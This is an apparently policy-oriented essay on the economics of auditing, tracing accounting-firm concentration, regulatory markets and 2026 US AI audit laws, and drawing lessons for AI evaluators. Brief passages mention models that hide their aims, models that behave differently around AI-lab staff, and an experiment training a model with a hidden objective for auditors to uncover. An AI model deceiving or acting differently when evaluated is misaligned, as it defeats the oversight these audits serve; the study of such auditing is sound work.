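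British audit guidance already allows one AI system to check another. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) announced the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative AI and AI agents. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), people, other language models or rule-based checks may review an AI system's output. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* notes that the human auditor remains responsible for the result. A firm could therefore replace nearly all of its junior reviewers with software, as long as someone qualified still signed the report.

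Catalini and colleagues warn that this may produce false confidence, because a checker built like the system it checks is likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 changes to a company's software and 100 are faulty. A human reviewer catches 80. An AI checker costs far less and looks better, because it catches 95 of 100 faults that engineers plant as a test. But if it tends to accept the mistakes that systems like itself make, it may catch only 50 of the real ones. The company would believe that five faults remained when there were 50.

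In their model, the size of this effect is an assumption, and it will vary in practice. A company can reduce the effect by using a checker from a different developer, or by combining AI with fixed rules and human review of samples. A good AI checker could also easily outperform a tired human reviewer. So there is a fair case that AI will let each expert oversee much more work, as Ide's scale effect requires.

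Someone would still have to find out whether the real figure was 95 or 50. The obvious way is to have people review a sample of the same changes without AI and compare what they find. Those people would need to be good at a job their employer had otherwise stopped assigning, and the employer would have to keep them in practice mainly for the test.

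## What follows when a few providers hold the expertise

A shortage of experts also limits how many good review firms an economy can support. The plurality premise is that no provider is indispensable, so clients can leave one that does bad work and a government can close it. Audits of large companies are the longest-running test of this premise, because four firms have done nearly all of them since 2002.

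### Why so few firms audit large companies

In America the Big Four audited companies that made up about 80 per cent of the stock market's value at the end of 2024, according to the PCAOB. Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026), a commercial survey, puts their share of the largest class of listed companies at about 90 per cent. In Britain, the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) reports that in 2024 the Big Four audited 87 per cent of the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, and earned 98 per cent of the fees. All 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor that year moved from one Big Four firm to another.

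Smaller clients have more choice. Between 2020 and 2024, other firms' share of audits of British "public interest entities" (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) rose from 22 to 40 per cent. So new firms can enter the business, but they have trouble winning the largest clients.

Fixed costs are one obstacle to new providers. The specialist with twenty clients breaks even at a fee of 0.35m, because each client contributes 0.25m towards fixed costs of 5m. A newcomer with the same costs and five clients would lose 3.75m a year at that fee. It would need twenty clients to break even, which is every client the specialist has.

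The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, asked large companies about the other obstacles. In its *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), 86 per cent said they would probably consider only the Big Four if they had to change auditors. Of those that ruled out smaller firms, 92 per cent gave the firms' capacity as an important reason, and 66 per cent gave their lack of offices in the right places. An audit of a multinational company can take hundreds of people. The four next-largest American firms together had about 2,600 fewer professional staff than KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four.

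Of the smaller audit firms that GAO surveyed, 74 per cent had no interest in taking on more large listed clients. A lawsuit over one huge client could ruin a small firm, and many were doing well from consulting that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act had stopped the Big Four from selling to their own audit clients.

An auditor's name matters more when buyers can't judge the quality of its work. If the accounts turn out to be false, directors who hired an obscure auditor will have to explain their choice, whereas few shareholders will blame directors who hired PwC. But an auditor becomes well known mainly by auditing well-known companies.

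Conflict-of-interest rules make auditors more honest, but they further limit a company's choice of replacement. Suppose a bank wants to replace Deloitte as its auditor. KPMG can't audit the bank because it is installing the bank's new accounting system, and EY audits the bank's closest rival, which makes the directors uneasy. That leaves only PwC. Some companies told GAO that they avoided hiring one of the four firms for consulting so that they could switch to it as their auditor.

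### From five firms to four

Mergers reduced the eight large accounting firms of the 1980s to five by 1998. KPMG and Ernst & Young (now EY) also planned to merge, which would have left four, but they abandoned the plan after the Justice Department objected.

In March 2002 the Justice Department charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, over the shredding of Enron documents. Clients began to leave at once, and partners and staff followed, so the firm was already collapsing when a jury convicted it in June. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave Andersen's clients extra time to file audited accounts. Most of the large clients moved to the four remaining big firms, and those clients then had fewer auditors to choose from.

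Andersen's collapse shows that a criminal charge can destroy an audit firm before any court has judged it, and that a later acquittal or successful appeal can't restore the firm. Three years later, prosecutors again had to decide whether to charge a major audit firm.

Between 1996 and 2003, KPMG designed and sold tax shelters that gave wealthy clients at least 11bn dollars in false losses. According to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), the scheme cost the government at least 2.5bn dollars in taxes. KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing, but the Justice Department deferred the prosecution and promised to drop the charge if the firm met certain conditions until the end of 2006. Attorney General Gonzales explained the decision in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference* (2005), saying that convicting an organisation can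 hurt innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy".

The conditions required KPMG to close two parts of its tax practice, accept an outside monitor for three years and pay 456m dollars. Of that sum, 128m was the fees KPMG had earned from the shelters, and 228m made up for taxes that the government could no longer collect because KPMG had withheld information. Only the remaining 100m went beyond repayment.

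Prosecutors also charged nine people, seven of them former KPMG partners, and later charged others. Punishing individuals is the obvious alternative when a firm is too important to close, but in 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG employees after finding that prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying their legal fees. KPMG had given in because it feared being charged itself.

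### Punishment and reputation when nobody can leave

The law professor Cunningham (2006) argued in *Too Big to Fail* that the KPMG decision created *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the losses. If the four firms concluded that no government would risk losing another of them, they had less reason to be careful.

Later cases fit this argument. In December 2010 New York's attorney general sued Ernst & Young, accusing it of helping the bank Lehman Brothers mislead investors before its collapse. In *Ernst & Young*, the journalist Sloan (2010) predicted that nobody would indict the firm, because an indictment could destroy it, and nobody did. The firm paid $99 million to settle with investors and $10 million to settle with New York, which had said that the firm earned more than $150 million in fees from Lehman. In 2018 prosecutors charged several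 people over a scheme to give KPMG secret information about which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. They did not charge the firm, which paid a civil penalty of $50 million the next year.

None of this proves that the firms became more reckless. Nobody promised to rescue them, their partners can still go to prison, and private plaintiffs can still sue, however important the firm is. GAO counted at least ten settlements or awards of $100 million or more involving auditors in the decade before its report. Most of its interviewees who commented on audit quality thought it had improved since 2002, and some credited the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Cunningham argues that moral hazard offsets part of that improvement, but no one has measured how much.

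Reputation becomes a weaker check for a similar reason. It disciplines an auditor only if clients can act on what they learn. A bank that could replace Deloitte only with PwC will probably stay with Deloitte after a scandal there, especially if PwC has recently had one too. In GAO's survey, 44 per cent of the large companies that had not recently changed auditors said the time, effort and cost of changing had weighed heavily in their decision.

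### What a large auditor has to lose

DeAngelo's argument that a large auditor has more to lose makes concentration look much better. She treats the profits an auditor expects from its existing clients as a kind of bond, which the auditor forfeits if those clients leave after discovering that it hid a fault.

Suppose each client is worth 2m in future profits to its auditor, a client will leave if the auditor reports a fault, and every client will leave if the auditor is caught hiding one. An auditor with five clients that finds a fault at one of them keeps 8m if it reports the fault. If it hides the fault, it keeps 10m if it isn't caught and nothing if it is. Reporting is therefore more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. An auditor with 200 clients keeps 398m if it reports the fault and risks losing 400m if it hides it, so reporting is more profitable if the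 chance is above 0.5 per cent. In general, the threshold is 1 divided by the number of clients.

This is a strong argument for large auditors, but it assumes that clients leave after a scandal. If an auditor with 200 clients loses only a tenth of its business, because the other clients have nowhere better to go, then being caught staying silent costs it 40m instead of 400m. The threshold then rises tenfold, to 5 per cent. An auditor with 200 clients in a market with many rivals might be more trustworthy than either a tiny auditor or one of the last four.

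Many studies have found that clients of the largest audit firms had more reliable accounts, with fewer signs that managers had adjusted their profits. This may not mean that large firms do better work, because clients choose their auditors and auditors turn down some clients. A well-run company may prefer a famous auditor, in which case its accounts would have been good whoever checked them.

In 2011 Alastair Lawrence, Miguel Minutti-Meza and Ping Zhang tried to remove this bias by matching each Big Four client with a similar company that used a smaller auditor. Most of the difference in quality disappeared. In 2017 Mark DeFond, David Erkens and Jieying Zhang tried thousands of ways of matching the companies and found that most showed an advantage for the largest firms. The dispute is hard to settle because almost none of the biggest companies uses a small auditor, so few of them can be matched.

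Inspections avoid part of this problem because inspectors grade the auditor's evidence, not the client's accounts. Like the American inspectors, the FRC finds better work at the largest firms. This supports DeAngelo's argument but doesn't show that four large auditors are better than eight.

### The price of losing another

*Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2015) estimates what clients would lose if one of the Big Four audit firms disappeared. The paper first uses listed companies' choices of auditor to estimate demand for each of the four, treating their audits as different products. It then removes one firm from the model and calculates how much worse off that firm's clients would be with their next choice.

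Suppose a company would pay up to 3.0m for an audit by EY and 2.8m for one by KPMG, and both charge 2.5m. It hires EY and gains 0.5m. Without EY it would hire KPMG and gain 0.3m, so it would lose 0.2m even if no fee changed. Gerakos and Syverson estimate the total loss of this kind at 1.4bn to 1.8bn dollars. Weaker competition would also raise fees by 0.47bn to 0.58bn a year, or 4 to 5 per cent of the 11bn that listed companies paid in 2010.

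The figures cover only the effects on clients, not on investors, who might lose more if audits were late or careless. They also count anything a client likes about its auditor as a benefit, which may include leniency.

Gerakos and Syverson use the same model to estimate the cost of mandatory rotation, a rule that companies must change auditors after a set number of years. The rule would reduce an auditor's fear of losing a client, but they estimate that it would cost clients about 2.7bn dollars if they had to change after ten years and up to 5.0bn after four. Rotation and the loss of an audit firm are both expensive because they rule out the auditor a company would have chosen.

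GAO ran a simpler simulation using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms would score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and three equal firms would score about 3,333. The simulation reassigned the clients of the smallest Big Four firm to other auditors in the same proportions as Andersen's clients had moved. The index for the whole American market rose from 2,300 to about 3,000. At the time, the Justice Department regarded any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

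GAO found little sign that concentration had made audits expensive. Large companies in industries where the audit market was 10 per cent more concentrated paid only about half a per cent more for audits, while the new audits of companies' internal controls added roughly 45 per cent to fees. GAO made no recommendations because every remedy it considered had serious drawbacks. For example, breaking up the firms might scatter the expertise that large clients need, and limiting the firms' liability might make them less careful.

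Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more worried. According to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2019), the CMA's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) described a fragile market with high barriers to entry and too little choice or resilience. The UK Government lists the CMA's main proposals as closer supervision of the directors who choose auditors, a separation between the Big Four's audit and consulting businesses, a review after five years, and compulsory joint audits of FTSE 350 companies. In a joint audit, two firms share the work and both sign the report. One would normally come from outside the Big Four, and would gain experience and a reputation that it couldn't get alone.

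The government did not make joint audits compulsory. In December 2025 the FRC still had no specific powers over competition, and firms outside the Big Four held 13 per cent of FTSE 350 audits, a share that had not grown in the previous year.

### The few who evaluate advanced AI

Perhaps a dozen organisations can examine the most capable AI systems in depth, though their work differs. The table lists some of the best known.

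| Evaluator | Main speciality |
|---|---|
| METR | How well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research |
| Apollo Research | Whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims |
| Transluce | Automated tools for studying how models behave |
| SecureBio | Whether models could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Irregular | Whether models can break into computer systems |
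| UK AI Security Institute | Government tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards |

A developer that wants to know whether a model hides its aims can't replace Apollo Research with SecureBio. For some questions there may be only two or three credible evaluators, fewer than there are large accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia when none of them has all the skills an audit needs. Consortia would cover more kinds of risk but leave fewer outsiders to give a second opinion.

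A second opinion is less useful if it relies on the same methods as the first. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of that 20 per cent comes from a flaw in a test they all use. All three will then miss the danger about 10 per cent of the time, and hiring a fourth evaluator who uses the same test will hardly help. Some models tend to behave differently with people from well-known AI organisations, which may be a flaw of this kind because it could affect every evaluator in the table.

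The evaluators also know one another well. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has three authors from METR, two from Apollo Research and one from Transluce, along with staff of other organisations that study or rate AI developers. A young profession needs standards, and the people who do the work are the best qualified to write them, but this leaves few outsiders to question the assumptions they share. Some of the people GAO interviewed had a similar worry about the Big Four's seats on the bodies that set accounting and auditing standards, although most did not.

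Several evaluators and research groups in this field, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Redwood Research, have received grants from the same foundation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). Even if the foundation never interferes in their work, sharing a funder means they could lose funding at the same time. If five evaluators each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their main funder in a given year, the chance that all five do so together is 1 in 100,000 if their funders are independent of each other, and 1 in 10 if they share one.

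Many evaluators learned their trade at the companies they now examine. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, both previously worked at OpenAI. Former employees know which records to ask for and can tell when an answer is evasive. They may also share their old colleagues' ideas about which dangers are realistic, and some may hope to return to those companies.

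Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that people who move between developers and auditors observe a cooling-off period. In so small a field, the cooling-off period would seriously limit who could audit each developer. If 300 people did this work and 30 of them arrived from developers each year, a two-year rule would keep 60, a fifth of the total, away from the companies they know best.

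### Where AI differs from accounting

No AI evaluator is too important to close the way KPMG was. A listed company can't operate normally without an audit, whereas in most places a developer can still release a model without one. If METR closed, the public would lose a source of information, but no product would have to leave the market. This would change if a law or an insurer made an evaluator's approval a condition of release. An evaluator with no substitute could then delay releases across a whole industry, and a regulator would hesitate to suspend it.

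The evaluators are also tiny compared with the companies they examine, and there are very few such companies. DeAngelo's argument works for an accounting firm with hundreds of clients, but an evaluator that depends on access to four developers is in the position of the small auditor in the example, with a threshold of 25 per cent. Its size can't keep it honest, though donors and a sense of mission may, as they seem to have done at METR.

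On the other hand, a small team can test an AI model from a single office if it has the skill, the computing power and the developer's permission. It doesn't need offices in a hundred countries, as a global accounting firm does. Governments have no simple way to create a fifth global accounting firm, but they could help new AI evaluators get permission, for instance by requiring developers to give several qualified teams the same access.

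However, the Big Four accounting firms may compete with newcomers for this market. They have the staff, clients and well-known names that small evaluators lack, and Langenbucher writes that PwC is reportedly the furthest ahead in selling AI audits. If business customers prefer reports from firms they recognise, the same four firms could dominate both AI auditing and accounting. AI auditing could then have the same conflicts of interest, since these firms also help their clients adopt AI.

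Only a few hundred experts are available, so keeping enough evaluators in business to give every question a second, independent team would take people away from questions that nobody has examined yet. A government or donor would have to decide which mistakes are dangerous enough to justify paying for the same work twice, and then insist that the second team do more than repeat the first team's tests.

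## Whether public licensing and inspection can repair the market

People who want private audits of AI now usually propose that government make companies buy audits, decide who may sell them, and check the sellers' work. The legal duty would create demand, and the checks would make bad audits easier to spot and riskier to produce. Licensing can't create experts quickly, as the queue for medical-device certificates showed, but it might fix the market reply's other premises well enough to save an amended version of it.

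### Regulatory markets

The best-known version comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argue that governments lack the speed and technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. A *regulatory market* splits the job between government and private regulators. Take self-driving cars:

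1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes per million miles.
2. Private firms devise ways to get carmakers to that outcome, such as tests or monitoring software, and apply for a licence to sell them.
3. The government licenses the firms whose methods it expects to work.
4. Every carmaker must buy regulatory services from a licensed firm, but it can choose which one and can switch.
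5. The government watches the crash figures, audits the private regulators, and suspends or closes those whose clients miss the target.

Competition is useful because the target is fixed. A private regulator that reaches the same crash rate with half the paperwork will attract clients, but a lax one will lose its licence when crashes mount up, even if its laxity attracts clients at first.

Licensing private regulators by their results requires an outcome that the government can measure. Crashes are common enough for this, but catastrophes caused by AI are too rare. Suppose the government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per developer per year, and lax regulators let it rise to 1 in 100. With five developers, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe (0.99⁵⁰). The government can't wait for results like these, so it has to judge the private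 regulators' methods, which is much closer to the technical work it hoped to leave to them.

### How to reward a private regulator

*Both eyes open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses game theory to study how the government should pay private regulators. The obvious method, paying a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, fails in the model.

Suppose a regulator oversees two developers and earns a bounty of 1m for each unsafe one it catches. A careful regulator would catch any unsafe developer, while a careless one would catch half of them. The developers know which kind they face, so they behave safely under the careful regulator and cut corners under the careless one. The careful regulator therefore earns no bounties while the careless one earns an average of 1m, so the bounty gives regulators no reason to become careful.

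Bova and his co-authors recommend what they call *vigilant incentives*. The government pays every regulator, except those that let an unsafe company through. Regulators then choose to be careful if

r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

Here g is the government's payment, r_h and r_l are what careful and careless regulators earn apart from that payment, and p_l is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company. p_l is squared because a careless regulator keeps the payment only if it catches both companies.

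If careful work costs an extra 0.4m and p_l is 0.5, the payment must exceed 0.4m/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.53m. If p_l is 0.8, it must exceed 1.11m. Improving a mediocre regulator takes a larger payment than improving a bad one, because the mediocre one is less likely to lose the payment.

The paper also simulates regulators and companies that gradually copy whichever strategies have been most successful. Vigilant incentives made many, but not all, regulators careful in the cases that mattered most.

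The formula leaves out misses that the government never discovers. If the government discovers only one miss in ten, the payment in the first example has to rise from 0.53m to 5.3m. Vigilant incentives are therefore cheap only if the government is good at finding what its private regulators miss.

### The American schemes of 2026

No American law yet combines the two main parts of a regulatory market, mandatory audits and licensed auditors. Illinois requires developers to buy audits but doesn't license the auditors. California and Connecticut will approve auditors but don't require anyone to hire them. Only a bill in Congress would do both.

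| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who checks the auditor | What a good report earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | The developer | Nobody | Compliance with the law |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Any company that wants an assessment | A state agency, which can withdraw its approval | Evidence that a court may consider |
| California AB 1405 (registry from 2029) | Whoever orders the audit | The same agency, after complaints | No extra benefit |
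| Connecticut pilot (from July 2027) | Companies take part by choice | The consumer protection department | A seal of approval |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The developer, from among licensed bodies | The Commerce Department | Compliance with the law |

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law covers developers with more than $500m in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

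The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives these auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, a right that most AI evaluators have never had. The developer can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. Because the developer writes the framework, it can make the framework easier to follow by committing to less.

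The Act also does little to help officials tell a good audit from a bad one. Even the state's attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report. The penalties, up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, apply to developers, not to careless auditors. For the smallest company the law covers, $1m is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Act, but Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that it describes a profession that does not exist.

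California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), lets the state recognise private bodies, called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs and the procedure for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings.

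An earlier draft was closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member state commission that would have set a minimum standard and a more demanding one for AI systems. Legislators removed the commission and both standards on 24 August. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the change but still called a state scheme for IVOs premature. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own tests and measures, so California will approve organisations without having decided what result they should achieve.

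Using an IVO also gives a developer little legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. Dean Ball's proposal would have given certified developers much stronger protection from lawsuits. Weaker protection attracts fewer companies, but does less damage if the audit was poor.

The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI rules to join a public registry from January 2029. Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards, but the final text drops this ban.

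The agency may investigate a registered auditor when somebody reports a violation. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that few people will report one. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to do so, and they are legally protected from retaliation. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead, and it may know little about AI.

Connecticut's consumer protection department will run a pilot in which it may approve up to five bodies to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The pilot will start on 1 July 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that it will last four years and that companies can earn seals of approval. Five bodies are few enough for officials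 to compare closely, so the pilot may produce some of the first evidence on whether approved verifiers differ in quality. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a commission in Virginia is studying how to license IVOs and that legislators there may consider a bill in 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most complete of these schemes, but it is only a bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement in September.

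The bill would apply its strictest rules to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5bn and spent at least $10bn on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess it continuously. At least every six months, the IVO would report its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have two weeks to say what it will do about any problems, and the IVO another week to say whether that is enough. An IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Private experts would therefore have public authority behind them, which ordinary auditors lack.

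The rules for revoking an IVO's licence resemble vigilant incentives. The department must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The department can also order a further assessment to check an earlier result.

But the developer would still choose its IVO, and the threat to revoke an IVO's license would be credible only if enough others could replace it. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO once the department had licensed one with room for a client. If only one or two IVOs qualified, the department would face the same choice that prosecutors faced with KPMG. The bill's drafters seem aware of this problem, since they would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many IVOs exist and what keeps others out.

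The bill would also override similar state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists the Illinois law among them. If the bill passes before 2028, the Illinois audits may never begin.

### Do inspections make auditors better?

Accounting has the longest record of public inspection, and research on the PCAOB is fairly encouraging. The PCAOB has authority to inspect all foreign auditors of companies listed in America, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared the auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The threat of inspection seems to have been enough to change how auditors worked, though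 countries that keep inspectors out may differ from the rest in other ways.

In a 2017 paper, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied audits of companies' internal controls. After inspectors found more deficiencies in an audit firm's work, the firm became more likely to give an adverse opinion on the controls of clients whose accounts contained errors. It also charged more, which suggests it was doing extra work. In DeAngelo's terms, these auditors became better at finding breaches, more willing to report them, or both.

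Brant Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett asked in 2020 whether investors noticed when auditors came under public inspection. Inspections of companies' auditors began at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors were already subject to inspection with those whose auditors were not yet. Share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures once a company's auditor came under inspection, as one would expect if investors trusted the figures more. This matters because a market can only reward quality that people believe in.

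Inspection also drives some auditors out. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008, and that these firms did worse work on average than those that stayed. Clients who moved to a better auditor benefited. But in a field with a dozen capable evaluators, similar exits could leave some questions with no evaluator.

None of these studies measures audit quality directly, and other reforms took effect at about the same time. Still, the studies used different methods and found effects in the same direction. The evidence that inspection improves audits is stronger than the evidence that reputation does.

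The PCAOB had advantages that AI inspectors would have to be given. It can open any registered firm's files, it is funded mainly by a compulsory charge on listed companies, and it could recruit from a large profession with agreed standards. Its 2025 budget was about $400m. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate by the state's Government Operations Agency that running an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5m to $10m a year. California has far fewer AI auditors to oversee than America has accountants, but that sum has to cover a website and fees as well as any investigations.

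The PCAOB's survival is also less certain than it was. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. The doubts about the PCAOB's latest results also showed that the public has as much trouble judging an inspector as a client has judging an auditor.

### Making certifiers pay for their mistakes

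Courts could do some of the inspector's work if people harmed by a bad audit could sue the auditor. In the laboratory experiment on credence goods, liability made sellers provide the right service. The case of the French breast-implant company PIP is a practical test of auditor liability.

European law required PIP to have a private body approve its quality controls, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice of its visits. It never examined PIP's business records or tested the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. If the inspectors had checked the purchase records, they might have found that PIP was buying far too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants it sold. French officials discovered the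 fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had the implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. The court left it to each country's law to decide whether a negligent certifier owed patients money. Schmitt lost in Germany. French courts disagreed with one another for years, until an appeal court in Paris confirmed in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

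A certifier can be liable in principle, but most of the people who relied on it may wait a decade or more to find out whether it is. That distant risk gives a manager little reason to pay for an extra test this week. Certifiers are also hard to sue for following loose rules. The European Union's new device law addresses the problem more directly by requiring unannounced visits at least once every five years.

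The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would not hold a licensed IVO liable for mere carelessness if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. Plaintiffs could sue it only over death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

There is a sensible reason for this. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage. No non-profit evaluator could pay such a claim, and few insurers would cover one, so full liability might leave nobody willing to apply for a licence. Frank Partnoy's idea of liability up to a limit is a middle option that would keep some money at stake. If a careless IVO had to pay, say, three years' fees, it could survive the loss but would still want to avoid it. Without such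 a penalty, deterring careless work depends almost entirely on the department noticing it and being willing to act.

### What an inspector has to know

In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. The FAA has the legal powers that AI auditors lack, but its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that these powers are of limited use if the agency doesn't understand what it is approving.

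The FAA has never employed enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX by November 2016.

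The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees each time the software acted, but did not update its submitted safety assessment, and important FAA staff did not learn of the change. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

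A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had tested it properly. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. A larger FAA team might also have been deceived, but engineers who worked on the system themselves would have had a better chance of noticing that the numbers had changed.

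The case against delegation is more complicated than this suggests, because the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became far safer. The people who approved Boeing's designs also worked for Boeing, and in an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. An IVO is at least a separate organisation from the company it reviews. But the gap in knowledge between the regulator and those it delegates to carries over to AI. The FAA could have taken back any of the 79 plans, but it had to know which ones were worth taking back.

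Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained the general problem in a 1990 paper on how companies learn from outsiders. They argued that the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, which they called *absorptive capacity*, depends largely on what one already knows about the subject. A company's research laboratory is therefore useful even if it invents nothing, because its staff can tell which outside inventions are good. They also warned that the capacity is hard to recover, because a company that stops investing in a field may no longer notice the developments that should make it start again.

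The same is true of an agency that licenses auditors. Suppose two organisations apply, each with its own test for whether a model is hiding its aims. Officials who have never run such a test can compare the applicants' qualifications and paperwork, but they can't tell which test works. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would have to find that every element of an applicant's plan was adequate. It could call on expert panels, but most of those experts work for AI companies or for organisations that would apply.

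Governments are competing with AI companies for a small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on California's earlier AI safety law, observes that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Of the report's 18 writers and advisers, one has since joined a California state agency, one has joined Anthropic and one, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

Britain's AI Security Institute is evidence that a government can build a capable team if it pays for one. An inspector also doesn't need to be as skilled as the people it inspects, because it can give every licensed body the same model with a hidden flaw and see which ones find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training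 data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. An inspector could use such a contest to learn both how good the auditors are and what access they need.

A contest still requires expertise, because somebody has to plant a flaw that resembles accidental ones. An auditor who is good at finding planted flaws may also be poor at finding real ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, writes in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. But the inspector needs far fewer experts to run a contest than to repeat every audit.

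### Where the shared resource ends up

The specialist charges each of the twenty firms 0.35m for a review that saves the firm 0.5m. Suppose a public inspector repeats two of the twenty reviews every year. It spends only 0.2m on reviewers' time, but it needs its own senior reviewers, tools and secure room, so it has the same 5m in fixed costs as the specialist. Its total cost of 5.2m comes to 0.26m per firm. Review and inspection together therefore cost 0.61m per firm, more than the 0.5m that a review saves.

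No firm would pay for this voluntarily, so the money has to come from a tax or a compulsory levy. It may still be worth having, because the total of 12.2m a year is well below the 20m the old in-house teams cost, and the reviews also protect other firms and the public.

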